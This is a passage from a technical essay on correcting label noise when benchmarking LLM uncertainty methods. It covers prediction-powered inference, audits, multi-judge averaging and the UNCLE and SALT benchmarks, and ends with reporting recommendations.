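If label errors are independent of the confidence scores, a small audit is enough to correct an AUROC. People check a random sample of the accepted claims and a random sample of the rejected ones. This gives estimates of a, the share of accepted claims that are correct, and b, the share of rejected claims that are wrong. Rearranging the formula for independent errors then gives

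true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (a + b − 1).

In the earlier example, a checker with 90% accuracy labelled text in which a tenth of the claims were wrong, and a + b − 1 was 0.49. A measured AUROC of 0.65 then becomes 0.5 + 0.15/0.49, or 0.81. (The true value was 0.80, and the difference is rounding.)

The precision of the correction depends on how many claims people audit. If they check 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims in this example, a + b − 1 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the corrected AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from b, so it is better to check more rejected claims than accepted ones. An audit of one model's text also can't correct the scores for another model, because b depends on how often the model is wrong. With the same checker, b rises from 0.50 to 0.79 if the model gets 30% of its claims wrong instead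 of 10%.

Even a perfect audit wouldn't change which method ranks first, because the formula divides every method's lead over chance by the same number. This division also magnifies the sampling error by the same factor as the leads.

Shared errors make the formula fail. On the hand-checked Vicuna claims, a + b − 1 was about 0.46 for FActScore, and claim-conditioned probability (CCP) had an AUROC of 0.74 under FActScore's labels. The formula changes this to 1.02, but an AUROC cannot exceed 1. It raises the AUROCs of the other four methods to between 0.80 and 0.83, although they were only 0.65 to 0.69 under human labels. The uncorrected scores were much closer to the human ones.

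### A few human labels and many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require independent errors. It combines automatic labels for all the claims with human labels for a random sample of them. To estimate the share of correct claims, for example, it computes

average automatic label on all claims + average of (human label − automatic label) on the sample.

Suppose a checker accepts 70% of 10,000 claims, and people label a random 300 of them. People accept 10% of the sample that the checker rejected, and reject 2% that it accepted. Adding the 8-point difference to the checker's 70% gives an estimate of 78%. Its standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the 300 human labels alone. Reaching 2.0 without the checker would take about 430 human labels.

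The cause of the checker's mistakes doesn't matter, because the human-labeled sample measures their net effect. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) applies the method to several real datasets, and in every case the confidence interval computed from the automatic predictions alone missed the true value. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) extends the approach to grading language models, where researchers may have only about 100 human labels.

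A poor checker can make the estimate worse. If the checker and the people disagreed on 25% of the sample instead of 12%, with the same correction of 8 points, the standard error would be 2.9 points, and the researcher would do better to ignore the checker. PPI++, a refined version, uses the data to decide how much weight to give the automatic labels. But *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that in some practical settings even PPI++ makes the estimate worse, and its intervals contain the true value less often than they should. With few human labels, the weight is also hard to estimate.

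AUROC needs a different version of the formula because it compares pairs of claims. A simple version computes each method's AUROC on the audited claims with human labels, subtracts its AUROC on the same claims with automatic labels, and adds the difference to its AUROC on all the claims with automatic labels. The table shows the results for the Vicuna data, with the 100 audited claims treated as a random sample.

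| Method | Automatic labels, 3,617 claims | Human minus automatic, 100 claims | Corrected AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | +0.04 | 0.70 |
| Token entropy | 0.60 | +0.04 | 0.64 |
| P(True) | 0.61 | +0.03 | 0.64 |
| Maximum probability | 0.60 | +0.02 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | +0.01 | 0.59 |

After correction, CCP still ranks first, with a plausible score. The audited claims were easier than the full set, but this advantage largely cancels out because both AUROCs in the subtraction come from the same claims. The labels differ on only about 23 claims, so the corrections could easily be off by several hundredths and are too imprecise to rank the other four methods.

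### Choosing which claims people check

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gets more out of each human label by dividing the data into groups and correcting each group separately, which can make the intervals considerably narrower. Accepted and rejected claims are natural groups for a fact-checker such as VeriScore, whose rejections were much less reliable than its acceptances.

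*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes a way to focus human checks on claims with doubtful automatic labels. The automatic labeller gives each label a confidence score, and people are more likely to check claims with lower scores. Each checked claim is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a claim with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. Omitting these weights would be a serious mistake in an uncertainty benchmark, because many uncertainty methods probably also give low confidence to the claims with doubtful labels, and the audit would contain too many of them.

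*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice between automatic labellers with different costs. A benchmark could use a cheap checker based on search snippets for most claims, a more expensive one that reads full pages for others, and people where both are unreliable. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets researchers look at the results while labelling continues and stop once the answer is clear, which would invalidate the guarantee of ordinary confidence intervals. This method estimates an average, so it would need adapting for AUROC.

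*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) measures how well such corrections recover a ranking, though it ranks language models rather than uncertainty methods. With true labels for 5% of the items, the estimated order had a correlation of 0.77 with the true order on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.45 to 0.89, although the paper describes the correlation as high. Many uncertainty methods score only 0.01 or 0.02 apart, so ranking them would probably require a larger audit.

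Labelling every claim by hand may be more affordable than it sounds. Labelling 2,500 claims instead of auditing 100 would reduce the standard error of the difference between two methods' AUROCs from about 0.05 to about 0.01, or to somewhat more than 0.01 if errors cluster within texts. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid in 2023, labelling 100 biographies of 25 claims each would cost $400. All of these corrections bring a score closer to the one human labels would give, and human labels also contain mistakes. A second annotator would double the price but would also show how far to trust the first.

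### Keeping the claims on which judges agree

Another approach is to have two judges label every claim, then discard the claims on which they disagree. If each judge is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the claims, and 1.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. If the judges make half of their mistakes on the same claims, they agree on 90% of the claims, and 5.6% of the remaining labels are wrong.

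Filtering therefore works best against mistakes that only one judge makes. The remaining mistakes are more likely to have a common cause that also affects some uncertainty methods, so the filtered set can still favour those methods.

Filtering out claims on which judges disagree removes hard claims. Judges are most likely to disagree about vague wording, obscure people and incomplete evidence, which are the cases where an uncertainty method is most useful. The filter behind *MUCH* removed 39% of the claims. Dentan and colleagues originally included a neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant claims, but dropped it because it caused most of the disagreements between annotators. They relied on the filter to remove the ambiguous claims instead.

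When two judges disagree on a claim, researchers could have people label it instead of deleting it. If the judges made independent mistakes, people would label 180 of every 1,000 claims, and about ten wrong labels would remain among the claims the judges agreed on. If the judges shared half their mistakes, people would label only 100 claims, and 50 wrong labels would remain. Researchers could find out which case applies by checking a random sample of the claims the judges agreed on.

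### Averaging over judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues keep every claim and average the results instead. They call their procedure SP-MoJI, for "selective prediction using mixture of judges and instructions". Several judging models label the same answers, with different prompts, and each set of labels gives an AUROC for each uncertainty method. The final score is the average over the K sets:

SP-MoJI = (AUROC₁ + … + AUROC_K) / K.

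The judges came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. With one prompt, they decide whether an answer means the same as the reference answer, and with the other, whether it is correct in light of the reference. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation of a method's AUROC, and using more than about ten judges added little.

The experiment computed an AUROC from each of 14 judges' labels, drew some of these AUROCs at random with replacement, and averaged them. The average of n such draws always has 1/√n times the standard deviation of a single draw, so averaging four draws halves it, even if all 14 judges have the same bias. The experiment shows how much a result can depend on the choice of one judge, but not how close the average is to the truth.

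Averaging AUROCs also doesn't remove the shrinkage caused by independent errors. If three judges are each right 90% of the time on text with 10% wrong claims, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has an expected score of 0.65 with each judge, and therefore an average of 0.65. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote on each claim is right 97% of the time, which raises the method's expected score to 0.74. A majority vote is therefore better than SP-MoJI at removing mistakes that only one judge makes, although SP-MoJI better shows how much the judges differ. Neither helps with a mistake that most of the judges share.

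Extra judges cost little for short answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues spent about $40 on all their judging, because each judge read a short prompt and wrote only two or three tokens. For claims from long texts, much of the work is finding the evidence. Searching once and giving every judge the same passages reduces that work, but then no judge sees a page that the search missed. Some judges should therefore use different evidence, such as Wikipedia for one and a web search for another.

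Ielanskyi and colleagues also tried a test that needs no correctness labels. They shuffled some of the words in the passage that a question refers to and checked whether a method's uncertainty rose as they shuffled more. Averaging probabilities over an answer's length helped methods on this test but hurt them in almost every other setting. The test avoids label errors, but it favors different methods and can't replace a comparison with correct answers.

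### Long answers about known facts

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the facts that each long answer must cover, which makes an answer key possible. One prompt asks for a paragraph about the film *V for Vendetta* that includes its length, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards.

The facts come from Wikidata, which stores each one as a subject, a property and a value. Yang and colleagues picked some subjects with many recorded properties and some with few, kept the most frequent properties in each domain, and manually removed unsuitable ones, such as database identifiers. GPT-4o then wrote the questions. The benchmark covers 319 people, 264 companies, 236 films, 171 astronomical objects and 76 diseases. It has 3,932 prompts for long answers and more than 20,000 short questions that each ask for a single fact.

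UNCLE tests whether a model expresses its uncertainty in words. Yang and colleagues first asked each model every short question five times and counted a fact as unknown to the model if all five answers were wrong. They then asked for the long answer, telling the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. In the long answers, the ten models expressed uncertainty about only 0.8% to 6% of their unknown facts, while correctly stating 79% to 96% of their known facts.

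After training on long answers that express uncertainty, Llama 3 8B flagged 41% of the facts it didn't know, up from 1%, but the share of known facts that it stated correctly fell from 82% to 58%.

A known answer makes labelling much easier but not error-free, because GPT-4o still has to find each fact in the paragraph and compare it with the stored value. In a human check of 100 samples, 5% of its labels for long answers were wrong. It sometimes accepted a partly correct list that included false items, or a long number that was only roughly right.

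The answer key can also be incomplete. For *V for Vendetta*, it lists only video on demand as a distribution format, although the film was first released in cinemas. A model that mentions only the cinema release could lose the point for a true statement. Claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention have the same problem, though it should be rarer for dates and names than for open-ended lists.

Yang and colleagues report no AUROCs, because a model in their test either expresses doubt about a fact or doesn't. But they say UNCLE is suitable for methods that give numerical scores. All models would then be tested on the same list of facts, and nobody would have to decide how finely to split the text. Omissions would need separate treatment, because GPT-4o is told to count a missing fact as wrong, and a method can't give a confidence score to something the model didn't write.

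A drawback of UNCLE is that the model doesn't choose its own content. A free biography may include a doubtful anecdote, a minor award or vague praise, but UNCLE covers none of these. It tests methods on standard facts, which are also the ones a model is most likely to have seen in a database or an encyclopedia.

### Tasks with one computable answer

In SALT, Amit and colleagues use tasks with exact answer keys, so they need no judges. A program generates the problems, so new ones cost almost nothing and a developer can't train a model on the test answers. The main results cover six tasks and more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

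| Task | What the model writes | Problems | Smallest units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | the output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | the truth values that follow from given formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| Matrix multiplication | the entries of the product | 300 | 863 |
| Kronecker product | every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | the complement of a DNA strand | 300 | 28,972 |
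| Words collection | all the words of one kind in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 |

Amit and colleagues score each task separately and average the results so that the DNA task doesn't dominate. Some answers are short: the matrix products have about three entries each, compared with 97 for an average DNA strand. The main results exclude two further tasks, mazes and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, because the team could not run every model on them.

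Amit and colleagues' main finding is that confidence scores rank large units much better than small ones. Pooled AUROC was significantly higher for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single entries. When they compared only entries from the same answer, many models scored only between 0.45 and 0.7. They write in a summary for general readers that a model may rate one line as riskier than another but fail to pick out the wrong item in that line.

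A program checked every entry, so label errors can't explain the weak results as they might for biographies. But part of the advantage for lines may come from their length. Summing the log-probabilities of all the tokens ranked units best, and this score tends to give longer lines lower confidence. Longer lines also have more chances to contain a mistake.

Exact matching can mark correct entries as wrong because they are out of position. If a model leaves out the first animal in a list of ten, every later animal is one place too early and counts as wrong. The omission gives no particular reason for lower confidence in the later animals, so the model's confidence in them looks misplaced. Amit and colleagues tried an alignment program that allows for such gaps, and measured accuracy rose, especially in the logic task. They kept exact matching for their main results, arguing that a correct number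 in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake. This argument is convincing for matrices but less so for a list of animals. They acknowledge that these shifts may contribute to the poor ranking of single entries.

Exact answers also allow controlled experiments. In the DNA task, each correct letter depends only on the input, so Amit and colleagues could change earlier letters in a model's answer without changing what the next one should be. Corrupting earlier letters lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting them raised it by 12. This experiment would be much harder with a biography, where changing one fact can change what the next sentence should say.

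SALT also found that models that reason step by step gave more accurate answers than otherwise identical models, but their confidence scores were worse at separating right entries from wrong ones. The size of the drop is unclear because the main text puts it at 23.3%, while an appendix gives a median of about 5%. As with CURE on biographies, part of the drop may occur because a more accurate model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

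### Whether such tasks say anything about biographies

One objection to SALT is that matrix products and DNA strands don't test knowledge of the world. A model gets a DNA letter wrong because it loses its place, not because it never learned the rule. Getting the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize wrong is a different kind of failure, and a method that detects one kind may miss the other.

These tasks also leave out uncertainty about wording, since the complement of A is always T. SALT therefore can't be used to measure how well CCP filters out harmless differences in wording. Amit and colleagues tested only methods based on token probabilities and methods that ask the model, not sampling methods or trained probes.

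They offer two kinds of evidence that their results carry over. One is that the models rank in much the same order by accuracy on SALT as they do on established benchmarks, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. This shows that SALT measures general ability, but a test that ranks models well can still rank uncertainty methods badly.

The more relevant evidence is how similarly the uncertainty methods rank on SALT and on other tests. Their rankings on AIME, a mathematics competition, correlated with those on SALT's lines at 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for calibration error. Agreement was weak on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. This roughly fits the objection, since AIME is closer to SALT's calculations and MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge. Neither test involves long factual texts.

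SALT is therefore more useful alongside a biography benchmark than in place of one. If a method leads on both, its lead is less likely to come from a checker's mistakes. If it leads only on biographies, it may be better at judging factual knowledge, or it may make the same errors as the checker, and a human audit would be needed to tell which.

### What a paper should report

A reader can check a ranking of uncertainty methods only if the paper includes enough detail to recompute it under different labels. The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per claim, containing the text it came from, the evidence, every judge's label and every method's confidence score. A paper should also include:

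- the exact models and prompts for splitting and labelling, and the date of any web search
- the number of claims labelled correct and wrong, and the number dropped at each step, with reasons
- a human audit for each writing model, with separate error rates for accepted and rejected claims
- every method's AUROC on the audited claims under both human and automatic labels
- pooled and within-response AUROC, with unverifiable claims counted as wrong and then left out
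- a confidence interval for the difference between the leading methods, from resampling whole texts

Researchers should choose the checker and its settings before they see how the methods rank, so that the choice can't favour their own method. If they use several judges, they should report the result for each one as well as the average, because the average can hide that one judge reverses the ranking of the methods.

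Ielanskyi and colleagues use Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, to summarize results across many datasets. Each pairing of a dataset and a model is a game, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated method has odds of about ten to one of winning. The ratings are easy to read, but an AUROC lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1, so papers should report the AUROCs alongside the ratings.

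*MUCH* comes close to this standard. Dentan and colleagues published the labelled texts, the token scores, their code, the scores of every method they tested and human labels for 200 answers. A reader who thinks a label is wrong can change it and recompute the ranking of methods.
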